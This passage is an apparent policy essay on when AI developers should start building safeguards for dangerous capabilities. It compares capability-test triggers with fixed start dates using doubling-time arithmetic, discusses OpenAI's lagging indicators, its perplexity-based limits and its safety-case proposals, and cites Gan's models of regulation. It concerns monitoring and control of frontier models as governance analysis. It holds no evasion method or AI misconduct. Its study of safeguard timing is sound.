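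But a test has to trigger work on a safeguard early enough for the work to be finished in time. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 1,000 hours, and the safeguard takes 18 months. If the horizon doubles every 400 days, the trigger should be a horizon of about 390 hours. If it doubles every 113 days, the trigger should be 35 hours, and if it doubles every 60 days, less than two hours, which models passed in 2025. Choosing the trigger therefore requires forecasting the doubling time, just as choosing a fixed date does.

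This problem nearly disappears for quick safeguards. If a safeguard takes a month to put in place, the trigger should be at about 950 hours with the slow doubling time and 710 with the fast one. So tests are a good way to decide when to restrict access to a model or switch on monitoring that a company has already built. A start date makes more sense for security against well-resourced thieves or for replacing old software across an industry, and some of that work should start now.

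A trigger can also depend on evidence that takes too long to collect. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical ability in AI research is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If that takes three months to establish, the company will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it can confirm that the threshold was crossed. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent. In Gan's first model, a pause that starts this late could increase the risk.

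Fixed dates fail differently, because they don't move when the pace of progress changes. If progress speeds up, models become dangerous before the date, and companies can still say they have met every requirement. If it slows down, companies pay for protection that nobody needs yet. Gan finds a similar trade-off between two kinds of rule. If a regulator fixes how much compute goes to each kind of research, the dates hold, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. If the regulator sets a ceiling on risk, the dates move instead. When safety research is half as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months, more than twice the limit.

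Tests also need a measure that outsiders can trust. OpenAI wants to base its limits mainly on *perplexity*, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models, because they come from internal code. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in their ability to attack a network.

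OpenAI has started to move its safety checks earlier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Checks during training would catch a dangerous ability before the company relies on the model, which would remove some of the uncertainty about internal use. OpenAI's proposal for common limits leaves open who would enforce them.
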